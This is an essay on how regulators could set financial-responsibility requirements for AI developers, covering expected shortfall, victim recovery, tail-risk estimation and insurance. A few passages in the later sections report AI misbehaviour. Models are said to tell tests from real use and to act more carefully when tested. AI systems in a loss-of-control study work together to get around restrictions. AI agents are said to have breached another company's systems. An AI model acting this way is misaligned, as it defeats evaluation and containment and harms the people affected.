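No accident can destroy more than exists, so a regulator could choose a maximum M and count every loss above it as M. This form of truncation always makes expected shortfall finite. The table shows the results for a Pareto tail with a 99.5% quantile of $1 billion.

| Largest loss counted | a = 2 | a = 1.1 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $5.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
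| $1,000 billion | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.9 billion | $24.1 billion |
| $10,000 billion | $2.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $10.2 billion | $50.5 billion |
| $100,000 billion | $2.0 billion | $7.8 billion | $12.5 billion | $103 billion |
| No maximum | $2.0 billion | $11.0 billion | Infinite | Infinite |

When the exponent is 2, the choice of maximum, M, makes almost no difference, because the far tail contributes so little. When it is 0.7, the requirement roughly doubles each time M rises tenfold. The regulator would then set the required amount mainly by choosing M, and could not use accident records to make that choice. The maximum in the last finite row is close to the world's annual economic output, which is a natural limit on losses but does not describe any particular accident. Chen and Wang warn that bounding an infinite-mean model can produce varying or even misleading results.

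The same choice is hidden in the invented developer's short list of losses, which stops at $1,000 billion. If experts added a $10,000 billion accident with a one-in-100,000 chance, expected shortfall would rise by $20 billion, from $24.4 billion to $44.4 billion, so the developer would benefit if they left it out.

A regulator could instead discard the most extreme cases. Chen and Wang list range value at risk, which averages the losses between two quantiles, among the measures that stay finite when the mean is infinite. For the invented developer, ignoring the worst 0.01% of outcomes and averaging the rest of the worst 0.5% gives a requirement of about $4.5 billion. That number is easier to estimate, but it leaves out the $1,000 billion accident, which was the reason for looking beyond the quantile.

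A liability cap sets the most a developer can owe, so nobody has to estimate that maximum. Expected shortfall would then measure what the developer might owe, but victims could still lose far more.

### Can anyone check the forecast?

Supervisors can backtest a quantile (check it against later outcomes) by counting how often losses exceed it. Statisticians argued for a long time about whether supervisors could also backtest expected shortfall.

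Forecasters who predict an average can be scored by the square of their error, and over many forecasts the person who reports the true average will do best. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best score, over many forecasts, to the person who reports its true value. In 2011, Tilmann Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable. According to Emmer, Kratz and Tasche's *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), his proof uses the fact that if two loss distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, any mixture of them has that value too.

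A small example shows why expected shortfall fails this test. Developer A has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and developer B has a 0.25% chance of causing a $20 billion loss. Each has an expected shortfall of $10 billion for the worst 0.5%. Now suppose a coin toss decides which developer's risks apply. The combined distribution has a 0.125% chance of a $20 billion loss and a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion loss, so its expected shortfall is $12.5 billion. But a forecast's average score for the mixture is the average of its scores for A and B. If a scoring rule makes $10 billion the best forecast for both A and B, it must also score $10 billion better than the correct answer, $12.5 billion, for the mixture.

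As a result, *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) explains, no scoring rule can rank competing forecasts of expected shortfall on its own by their errors. This looks like a serious defect in a financial-responsibility rule, because a developer and a regulator might disagree by billions of dollars, and even a long record of losses would give them no reliable score for settling the dispute.

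The objection is narrower than it seemed, because Fissler and Ziegel proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that expected shortfall and the quantile are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. In the example, A's 99.5% quantile is $10 billion and B's is zero. A forecaster who has to report both the quantile and expected shortfall therefore gives different answers for A and B, which removes the contradiction.

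Gneiting then joined Fissler and Ziegel in applying their proof. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) distinguishes between two kinds of backtest. Traditional backtests check whether a model's estimates are correct. Comparative backtests check whether the model does better than a standard method, and only these require a scoring rule.

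Fissler and colleagues simulated 250 days of trading 10,000 times. When a bank's own model ignored useful information that the standard method included, the traditional tests tended to accept the bank's model, while the comparative tests could identify the better method. They also suggest that a regulator could reverse the burden of proof, so that a bank must show that its model outperforms the standard one, much as a drug company must show in trials that a new medicine works. An AI regulator could ask the same of a developer that wanted to use its own risk estimates.

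One simpler check is to test quantiles at several levels together. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) does this because an average of quantiles further and further into the tail approximates expected shortfall. Another is to base backtesting on the quantile itself, which regulators still wanted to do when the Basel Committee proposed the switch, according to *In-depth introduction*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

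All of these methods need losses to test against. A bank with 250 trading days a year has about six days a year in its worst 2.5%. A developer whose regulator averages the worst 0.5% of years would need about 1,250 years of data to have six such years. The dispute over elicitability is therefore mostly settled for banks, but AI developers would still have too little data even with a perfect scoring rule.

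### The average does not pay for the worst accident

Even a correct expected shortfall does not cover every loss. The invented developer's expected shortfall of $24.4 billion would pay for the $20 billion accident in full, but for only 2.4% of the $1,000 billion one. A regulator could average a smaller fraction of cases, but averaging the worst 0.01% would raise the requirement to $1,000 billion, which no developer or insurer could provide.

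The shortage is also larger when the tail is heavier. With a Pareto tail exponent of 2, a developer that holds funds equal to its 0.5% expected shortfall has a one-in-800 chance each year of causing a loss larger than those funds, and that loss would on average be twice as large as them. With an exponent of 1.1, the chance falls to about one in 2,800, but the average loss would be 11 times those funds.

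## Which measure protects the victims and not only the company?

Solvency tests for banks and insurers usually measure a firm's net worth, its assets minus its debts. Any surplus at the end of the year belongs to the shareholders, but if net worth is negative, they can walk away and the creditors bear the shortfall. People harmed by an AI accident would be among the creditors. They gain nothing from the developer's surplus, so they care about the size of any shortfall.

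### Gains that go to the owners

Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari (2014), in *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions*, call a test surplus invariant if its result depends only on a firm's shortfall, max(−X, 0), where X is the firm's net worth, and not on its surplus. Suppose two developers would fall short by the same amounts in the same circumstances, but one would make its owners much richer the rest of the time. Under a surplus-invariant test, either both pass or both fail.

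Expected shortfall can fail to protect victims when a regulator applies it to net worth, because surpluses in some outcomes offset unpaid claims in others. Suppose the regulator averages a developer's worst 1% of outcomes for the year. In half of them the developer is $20 billion short of what it owes victims, and in the other half it has a surplus of $10 billion. The average is a shortfall of $5 billion, so the developer fails. Now suppose the developer finds a more profitable use for its model, which raises the surplus to $20 billion but doesn't change the disasters. The average is now zero, so the developer passes. Victims still face a 0.5% chance each year that $20 billion of what they are owed will go unpaid, which averages $100 million a year.

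| Test applied to the worst 1% of outcomes | Surplus of $10 billion | Surplus of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average net worth (expected shortfall) | $5 billion short: fails | $0: passes |
| Average shortfall, counting any surplus as zero | $10 billion short: fails | $10 billion short: fails |
| 99% quantile | 0.5% chance of a shortfall: passes | 0.5% chance of a shortfall: passes |

The quantile is surplus invariant, but it passes the developer both times because it ignores the size of the shortfall.

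Surpluses matter more for AI developers than for insurers. An insurer's profit in a good year depends mainly on its premiums and the income from investing them. A developer's possible gains are much larger, as Anthropic's $2 trillion market value suggests, and a more capable model might increase both the developer's profits and the damage a disaster would cause. Expected shortfall counts only the gains in the worst 1% of outcomes, so a small chance of huge profits would not help a developer pass, but profits in nearly every disaster-free year would.

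The developer could also enlarge the gamble. If every figure in the last column were ten times as large, average net worth would still be zero, but victims would be $200 billion short. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) finds the same weakness when regulators use expected shortfall to restrain investors who seek tail risk. Expected shortfall grows in proportion to the size of the position, so an investor who finds a profitable position with zero measured risk can enlarge it without breaking the limit.

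A firm's surplus arguably deserves some weight. Koch-Medina and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on diversification, caution that their model covers a single period, and that creditors or society may benefit from a surplus. A profitable firm can keep paying claims for years, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon. An AI developer's profits would help victims this way only if it kept earning revenue after the accident.

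### The same offset inside the $24.4 billion

The invented developer's expected shortfall of $24.4 billion came from third-party losses alone, with no profits in the calculation. It still contains a smaller version of this offset. Suppose the developer has exactly $24.4 billion available, and take the worst 50 of 10,000 imagined years again:

- In one year losses are $1,000 billion, and victims go short by $975.6 billion.
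- In nine years losses are $20 billion, and $4.4 billion is left over each time.
- In 40 years losses are $1 billion, and $23.4 billion is left over each time.

The money left over in the other 49 years adds up to $975.6 billion, which equals the shortfall in the worst year because the amounts above and below an average always balance. But the victims of the worst year cannot collect that money, so a developer can meet the requirement in full and still leave them with almost nothing.

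A developer may also be able to choose who bears the shortfall. *Capital Requirements and Claims Recovery* (Munari, Weber and Wilhelmy, 2021) describes a company that will owe 1 in a good year and 100 in a bad one, where the bad year has half the probability that the regulator tolerates. The company can sign a contract that gives up money in the good year for an equal amount in the bad year. If it exchanges 100, it can pay everyone in both cases, and its owners are left with nothing. If it exchanges nothing, its owners keep 100 in the good year and its creditors receive nothing in the bad one. Both choices pass an expected-shortfall test and a quantile test, so the owners will choose to exchange nothing.

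Munari and colleagues also prove the general case. A firm that passes either test at the 0.5% level has at least a 99.5% chance of paying its creditors in full. But the tests guarantee only the same 99.5% chance that creditors will recover half of what they are owed, or even 1% of it.

### Counting only the shortfalls

The middle row of the table above shows one remedy. The regulator sets every surplus to zero before averaging, so gains in one case cannot offset shortfalls in another. Koch-Medina and colleagues call the result the expected tail loss. The regulator must allow some shortfall, because a limit of zero would pass only firms that could never default. With a limit of $10 billion, the developer in the table would barely pass in both columns.

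A dollar limit is harder on large firms. A developer with twice the shortfalls of one that just meets the limit would fail, but it could split into two companies that each passed. A regulator could prevent this by assessing companies under common ownership together, as it could with a probability threshold. Stricter treatment of large firms may be desirable anyway. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* argues that limits should tighten as an institution grows, since a larger one ought to be able to manage its risks better.

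Some such compromise is unavoidable if the regulator looks only at net worth. He and Peng (2017), in *Surplus-Invariant, Law-Invariant, and Conic Acceptance Sets*, consider tests that have three properties:

- The owners' surplus makes no difference.
- The result depends only on the probabilities of different levels of net worth, which lets a regulator check a firm's model against past data.
- Multiplying every outcome by the same number makes no difference.

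They prove that, under a mild technical condition, any test with all three properties must be a quantile test. So a regulator who wants all three has to accept a test that does not measure the size of the shortfall.

Requiring a coherent measure also leaves few choices. The 2014 paper by Koch-Medina and colleagues shows that a coherent, surplus-invariant test must essentially be a list of scenarios in which the firm has to pay in full, with no limit on what happens in any other scenario. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades on financial exchanges, work roughly like this. *Surplus-invariant risk measures* (2017) reports that many exchanges use a scenario method from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange to set the deposits they require from traders. A clearing house has no share in a trader's gains, so only the possible losses matter to it. Victims of an AI accident likewise have no share in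 the developer's gains, but they cannot demand a deposit.

He and Peng's result applies only to tests of net worth. A regulator can avoid it by looking separately at how much victims would be owed and how much money would be available to pay them.

### What victims are left without

The expected uncompensated loss measures victims' protection most directly. It is the average amount by which their losses exceed the money available to pay them, or E[max(X − A, 0)], where X is the loss and A is the money available. It equals the area under the exceedance curve to the right of A, because the available money covers the area to the left.

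The insurance version, called the expected policyholder deficit, comes from Butsic's *Solvency Measurement for Property-Liability Risk-Based Capital Applications*, an actuarial paper from the early 1990s. Butsic compares two insurers that each have $13,000 and expect to pay $10,000 in claims. Each has a 20% chance of running out of money. When that happens, one owes $13,100 and is $100 short, while the other owes $18,000 and is $5,000 short. On average, policyholders lose $20 with the first insurer and $1,000 with the second. A test based on the probability of running out of money would rate them equally safe.

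Butsic describes limited liability as a financial option. Policyholders have in effect given the insurer's owners the right to abandon part of what they owe, and that right is worth the expected deficit, adjusted for interest. He notes an argument that customers who buy cheap policies have already been compensated for bearing this risk, whereas people harmed by another company's AI agent have not.

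The table shows how much of their losses the invented developer's victims would recover if it had only the required amount available.

| Rule | Required amount | Recovered after a $1 billion accident | After a $20 billion accident | After a $1,000 billion accident | Expected uncompensated loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity cap | $0.5 billion | 50% | 2.5% | 0.05% | $122.5 million |
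| 99.5% quantile | $1 billion | 100% | 5% | 0.1% | $117 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% | $24.4 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.4% | $97.6 million |
| Worst scenario | $1,000 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 |

The expected loss is $128 million a year. Victims would receive no compensation for 96% of it under the cap, 91% under the quantile and 76% under expected shortfall. The expected-shortfall rule requires more than 24 times as much money as the quantile rule and reduces the uncompensated loss by only a sixth. This average reduction understates the rule's value to victims of the $20 billion accident, who would recover all their losses instead of 5%.

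A richer developer would leave less of the victims' losses unpaid. If victims could claim against all of a developer's $211 billion, the expected uncompensated loss would be $78.9 million under any of the first three rules. Those rules would increase what victims could collect only by ensuring that some of the money was still there.

### Could a regulator set the amount this way?

Butsic suggests limiting the deficit to a fixed share of expected losses, and uses 5% in one illustration. For the invented developer, 5% of $128 million is $6.4 million a year, and the developer would need $936 billion to meet that limit. The worst accident accounts for so much of the expected loss that no amount the developer could afford would come close to meeting it. If that accident cost $2,000 billion instead of $1,000 billion, the developer would need about another $1,000 billion to stay within the same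 dollar limit. If the tail were so heavy that the average loss was infinite, the expected uncompensated loss would be infinite however much the developer had set aside.

A regulator would therefore need some other way to decide how much shortfall to allow. As late as 2013, Butsic wrote in *An Economic Basis for Property-Casualty Insurance Risk-Based Capital Measures* that nobody had published an analytical method for using economic principles to choose among these measures or set their level. One simple approach is to compare the benefit of an extra dollar to victims with the cost of keeping that dollar available.

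An extra dollar helps victims only in years when losses exceed the money already available. For the invented developer, an extra dollar is worth 1.1 cents a year to victims below $1 billion, 0.1 cents between $1 billion and $20 billion, and 0.01 cents above that. If keeping a dollar available costs half a cent a year, only the first $1 billion is worth requiring. That is the 99.5% quantile, because on this reasoning the best amount is always the one that losses exceed with a probability equal to the yearly cost of keeping a dollar available.

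This is a better argument for a probability threshold than the reasons regulators gave for one in 200 or one in ten million, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a dollar is worth the same to a shareholder and to someone who has lost a home. If the regulator valued the victim's dollar ten times as highly, the best amount to require would rise to $20 billion, and only a weight of more than 50 would justify requiring more. The second is that the required amount doesn't affect how careful the developer is, although correcting the incentives of judgment-proof companies is one of the main reasons for the rule.

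### A minimum share for victims

An average can also hide how unevenly the shortfall is distributed. Under the expected-shortfall rule, the entire average shortfall of $97.6 million a year comes from one accident whose victims would recover 2.4% of their losses. Munari and colleagues propose a measure called recovery value at risk, which limits the chance that creditors recover less than various fractions of what they are owed. The regulator sets a lower limit for each smaller fraction. The limits in this table are invented.

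| Share of losses that victims should recover | Allowed chance of recovering less | Money the invented developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| At least half | 0.05% | $10 billion |
| At least a tenth | 0.005% | $100 billion |

The developer must satisfy every row, so its required amount is $100 billion. The first row is the ordinary quantile test, and the others cover the cases it ignores. The calculation uses quantiles, so it gives a finite answer even when the average loss is infinite. A legislature could explain this measure to the public fairly easily, as a promise about how much of their losses people would get back.

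Its weakness is in the last row, where the regulator has to know whether the chance of a $1,000 billion accident is above or below 0.005%. If experts revised their estimate from 0.01% to 0.004%, the required amount would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion. The amount would therefore still jump suddenly, as it does with a single quantile, but at probabilities that are even harder to estimate. And $100 billion is already far more than any insurer offers.

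### Whether the money reaches the victims

All these figures assume that the developer's money goes to the victims, but in a bankruptcy victims would generally share it with other creditors. If the invented developer had $24.4 billion when it caused its $20 billion accident and owed another $60 billion to creditors who ranked equally with the victims, the victims would receive $6.1 billion instead of $20 billion.

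Across all three accidents, the expected uncompensated loss would be about $110 million a year instead of $97.6 million, even if the developer could still pay for its $1 billion accident in full. Sharing the money with other creditors would therefore cancel about two-thirds of what victims gain when the regulator replaces the $1 billion quantile with expected shortfall. Bankruptcy would also bring legal and administrative expenses, which Munari and colleagues leave out of their model but note can substantially reduce what creditors recover.

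A legislature could deal with this by giving victims' claims priority in bankruptcy. But lenders would then charge more or demand collateral, and priority does not stop a company from spending the money before the accident. Ring-fencing reserves the money for victims and keeps the company from spending it. The developer puts the required amount in a trust or escrow account that can pay only victims' claims, or buys an insurance policy that can pay only victims. The launch rules already require something similar for the deductible on a company's insurance.

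A ring-fenced fund also has to hold suitable assets. If the developer filled it with $24.4 billion of its own shares and they lost 90% of their value after the accident, only $2.4 billion would be left for victims. Government bonds would be much safer. This is another reason to look at assets and liabilities together, since a fund that is large enough in most years may be too small when victims need it.

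Insurance avoids this problem only for the harm that the policy covers. A developer might buy $24.4 billion of cover that pays for its own interrupted business or for refunds to its customers, and third parties would get none of it. Liability policies also generally exclude harm that the policyholder intended. It is unclear how courts would apply such an exclusion when a criminal used the model deliberately, or when an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to. If a $24.4 billion policy excluded half of the invented developer's accidents of each size, the expected uncompensated loss would rise from $97.6 million to $112.8 million a year.

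A financial-responsibility rule should therefore specify what the cover must pay for, as well as how much. It could require policies to cover third-party harm from misuse and from a model's own actions. It could also follow the launch rules, under which an insurer must pay victims even if the company has broken the terms of its policy. Insurers would charge more for such cover, and some might refuse to sell it. Victims would also depend on the insurer being able to pay. Butsic argues that insurers should be held to the same standard of solvency for claimants outside the contract as for policyholders, which would matter if one AI failure produced claims against many insurers at once.

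### Deaths, and harms that money cannot repair

Whether victims are fully compensated also depends on the price the regulator puts on a death. If an accident killed 5,000 people, a $24.4 billion fund would cover the whole cost at the FAA's $3 million per casualty, but only about half of it at the Department of Transportation's $9.6 million. The lower price would reduce the expected uncompensated loss without changing the harm to victims.

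Basing the required amount on what courts would award would also give developers less reason to protect children, retired people and the poor. Courts generally base much of the award for a death on the income the person would have earned, so awards for these groups tend to be lower. The FAA's flat sum per casualty avoids this, although a single figure is bound to be too low for some families.

However high a value is put on a death, the compensation goes to relatives or an estate, not to the person who died. When we calculate the expected uncompensated loss, we treat the death as fully compensated once they have been paid in full. That may be a reasonable convention for a few deaths, since the relatives have lost income and need support. It makes much less sense when an accident kills whole families, or so many people that few claimants are left.

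Money also helps victims only if it can buy what they need. After an accident that destroyed a city's hospitals or a country's power grid, $1,000 billion could pay for rebuilding, but not for the treatment people had needed in the meantime. If AI caused human extinction, as some researchers fear it could, nobody would be left to make a claim. For such harms the shortfall has no meaningful dollar value, and increasing the required amount would not reduce it. A legislature would need to prevent them directly, for example with the power to halt a dangerous model, or try to discourage them through damages for near misses, which courts could award before a catastrophe happened.

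## Can the tail of AI losses be estimated well enough?

The calculations so far have assumed that the invented developer's worst accident has a 0.01% chance of happening each year and would cost $1,000 billion. A real regulator would have to estimate both numbers for a kind of accident that has never happened.

Suppose a different developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss above $1 billion, and that losses above that amount follow a Pareto tail. The table shows how much the results change across three values of the tail exponent.

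| Tail exponent | 99.5% quantile | Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% | One-in-10,000 loss | One-in-ten-million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $10 billion | $316 billion |
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion | $22 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| 1 | $2 billion | Infinite | $100 billion | $100 trillion |

A regulator using the 99.5% quantile could choose the wrong exponent from this table and still be off by only $0.6 billion. At the FAA's threshold of one in ten million, the same mistake could change the amount from $316 billion to roughly the world's annual economic output. A regulator has some hope of estimating the loss only at thresholds where it is far smaller than a catastrophe, because the estimate at more extreme thresholds depends almost entirely on the exponent.

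### What a clean record can show

Suppose five developers each operate for four years without causing a loss above $1 billion. If each developer had a 14% chance of causing such a loss each year, they would get through those 20 developer-years without one only about 5% of the time. The record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 14%. To rule out probabilities above 1%, the five developers would each need about 60 years without such a loss.

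A longer record would also mix very different products. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in two years, so a safe record with older models is weak evidence that newer ones are safe.

The exponent is even harder to estimate, because estimating it requires data on the sizes of several accidents. If the true exponent were 1.5, a standard estimate from ten accidents would have a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 2.4, which is wider than the range of exponents in the table. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing an accident each year, ten accidents would take about 200 years.

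A regulator who extrapolated to the tail from smaller, more common losses would have to combine different kinds of loss. CSIS lists several, all of which it attributes to AI systems producing false content, including the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada, the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A chatbot's mistake, a fraud and a dispute over training data have little in common, so there is no reason to expect one curve to fit all three.

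Small losses could also be getting rarer relative to use while the largest losses grow. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The largest loss from a single incident appeared to rise over a similar period. According to the paper, the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But if both trends are real, an insurer that judged risk by counting ordinary claims would think it was falling even though the tail was getting heavier.

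### Breaking an attack into steps

When there are too few accidents to count, researchers can divide a possible disaster into steps and estimate each one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. They multiplied the number of attackers by the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does.

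Suppose 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubled all four numbers, the expected damage would be $1.6 billion a year.

Murray and colleagues asked experts how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity tests. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and all nine gave estimates for ransomware attacks against smaller companies. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each number, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their answers. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five different experts.

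In seven of the nine cases, the estimated expected damage was higher with the AI systems available in 2025. But where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the humans sometimes expected an increase more than ten times as large. The human estimates also had heavier tails for more capable AI systems, while the simulated estimates showed no clear pattern. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

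Even if the numbers were reliable, a regulator could not use these models to set a required amount. The models estimate the average yearly damage from one kind of attack by all attackers together, but the regulator needs to know the chance that one developer's losses will exceed a given sum. The researchers also fitted the experts' answers about damage to distributions with an upper limit, so their method cannot produce a Pareto tail.

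*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, also found that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attacks turn out ten times as common as expected, and a 10% chance that each does ten times as much damage as expected. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that total damage is 100 times as high as expected. If one cause, such as a more capable AI model, always produces both, the chance is 10%, even though the experts' separate estimates of attack numbers and damage are the same.

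### Asking experts for the answer directly

The largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. It asked about catastrophes directly, without modelling the steps that lead to them. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy. Assuming companies and governments added no further safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

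A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. If five developers were equally likely to be responsible, each would have roughly a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, about 100 times the invented developer's chance of its $1,000 billion accident. If developers had to pay for all of these losses, even the 99.5% quantile would be above $100 billion. So experts may disagree about the thresholds that looked easy to estimate, as well as about the far tail.

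There are good reasons not to put the 21.5% into a formula. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how precisely they measured the panel's average opinion, which could be far from the truth. The experts rated only risks in their own field, and people may choose to study a danger because they already think it is serious. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that experts may give too much weight to recent, widely publicized failures.

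A regulator might turn to language models for cheaper and more consistent estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the models' average estimate was 10.2%, and that newer models disagreed less than older ones. Human experts showed no such agreement. The models may agree because they learned from similar text, in which case asking 200 of them provides little more evidence than asking one.

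### Why testing a model does not give a probability of loss

Developers and outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. A test can show that a model has such an ability, but Jackson and colleagues explain that it does not show how likely anyone is to use the ability for harm, or how much damage would follow. Both depend on who has access, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

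Even a test of actual behaviour leaves a lot of uncertainty about losses. Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 trials. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures a day. Almost all might cause no damage, but the required amount depends on the few that do, and the trials provide no information about those.

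This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models could distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test could pass all 1,000 trials and still fail often with customers, and more trials would not fix this.

Researchers who study loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's authority, must use simulations because they cannot safely cause a real one. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a risk score predicts failures in contained scenarios, including some where several AI systems work together to get around restrictions. Such a score could help a regulator judge which of two models is riskier. To turn it into a yearly probability, the regulator would need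 to know how often the simulated situations arise in real life and how much harm they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into a loss of control.

### Scenarios and near misses

Insurers have long dealt with rare disasters by writing scenarios. They describe an event, work out which customers it would hit and add up the claims. Their main worry about AI is accumulation, the risk of many claims at once because many firms rely on the same few models. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The risk is smaller where firms keep a second supplier's model ready as a backup.

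The Lloyd's insurance market and researchers in Cambridge have built cyberattack scenarios with estimated losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for similar scenarios for AI, including the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, but these would reach only about the 99.5% quantile. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says the mathematics for correlated losses is mature, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the correlation. Modellers would have to estimate it from events such as cloud outages. These may be a poor guide to an attack by an AI agent that keeps spreading, because an outage ends when engineers restore the service.

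The incidents of 2026 provide more direct evidence. In July, OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil (2026) argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the weakened safeguards and failed containment behind this breach are the same failures that the worst scenarios would involve. None of the recent incidents that Baker Botts considered caused more than $1 billion in damage.

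Near misses like this can greatly improve an estimate of how often containment fails. Suppose experts think a developer's agents are equally likely to break into an outside system once a century or once every two years. If a break-in happens in the first year, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of the higher rate.

The incidents provide much less evidence about the chance that a breach will become a disaster. If ten breaches had all ended harmlessly, the chance that the next one would cause a catastrophe could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Those ten breaches might have been harmless for a reason that will not last, such as the limited abilities of the agents involved. A regulator could use near misses to decide which safeguards a developer must fix, but not to estimate whether the worst loss would be $20 billion or $1,000 billion.

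### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to do no better with AI than they did with cyberattacks. They argue that insurers covered cyberattacks for more than two decades without learning to price the risk well or reduce it much.

Companies did not have to report most attacks, so cyber insurers had few reliable figures. Attackers also changed their methods. Insurers did not expect the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers judged a customer's defences mainly by questionnaire and usually based premiums on the customer's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore often saved nothing on its insurance.

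Insurers also struggled to learn from the claims they paid. Lawyers who managed the response to a cyberattack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which defences had failed, because a court might later see the record. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, helping developers limit their legal liability without making AI systems safer. They favour laws that require companies to report risks and incidents, as California's SB 53 does.

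The comparison is strongest for the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI. An insurer cannot afford to send engineers to each of them, but it could afford to inspect five frontier developers that each buy hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, if the developers allowed it. Cyber insurers have also improved somewhat. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they now agree on some minimum precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, and large insurers began sharing data in 2021. But the sharing began more than 20 years after the market did, and AI is changing faster.

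Insurers normally recover from a bad estimate by raising their prices, as they did the year after the ransomware losses. An insurer that underestimated the chance of a very large AI accident might go bankrupt before it could do the same.

### AI against the insurers' own criteria

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner published nine criteria for deciding whether private companies can insure a risk, and they are now standard in the insurance industry. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how often they happen, how large they are on average, how large they could become, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. The other four cover affordable premiums, adequate coverage limits, public policy and the law.

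In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, applied the list to generative AI. It used a survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three criteria outright, had serious problems with five and passed one. CSIS names two of the failures as the maximum possible loss and customers knowing more than insurers. It describes the third inconsistently, once as the frequency of losses and once as their average size.

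Compulsory insurance could solve some of these problems. The policy limit caps the insurer's loss on one developer, and a law could make developers open their records to insurers. Even with both, no one would know how much harm lies above the limit. The Geneva Association was also assessing all businesses that use generative AI, so its results are only indirect evidence about a few frontier developers.

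### Insuring what nobody has seen

Weil replies that insurers have never waited for a complete record of losses. They covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history, and in 1957 they formed pools to insure nuclear reactors that had never melted down. An insurer can cover a risk without knowing the true probability of an accident, as long as it can set a price at which it is willing to bear that risk. It can set the price high when the evidence is thin.

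*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurer, gives the best evidence for this view. Nuclear insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report of the time estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. The insurers had little data, but they employed engineers and inspected the plants.

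That success was in estimating how often accidents happen, not how large they could become. The nuclear pools sold a limited amount of cover, and Price-Anderson capped what operators owed beyond that, so the insurers never had to price the far tail. Satellites are even easier to insure because most policies cover the satellite itself, and the owner knows what it cost.

An insurer's extra charge for uncertainty, which Weil calls a tax on opacity, could still give developers a reason to be more open. Suppose an insurer offers $500 million of cover but knows only that the chance of a full claim is between 0.5% and 3% a year. A fair premium is between $2.5 million and $15 million, and a cautious insurer charges $15 million. If the developer lets inspectors in and they establish that the chance is at most 1%, the premium falls to $5 million. Saving $10 million a year would be a weak incentive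 for a company of Anthropic's size, but it would matter more to a small developer.

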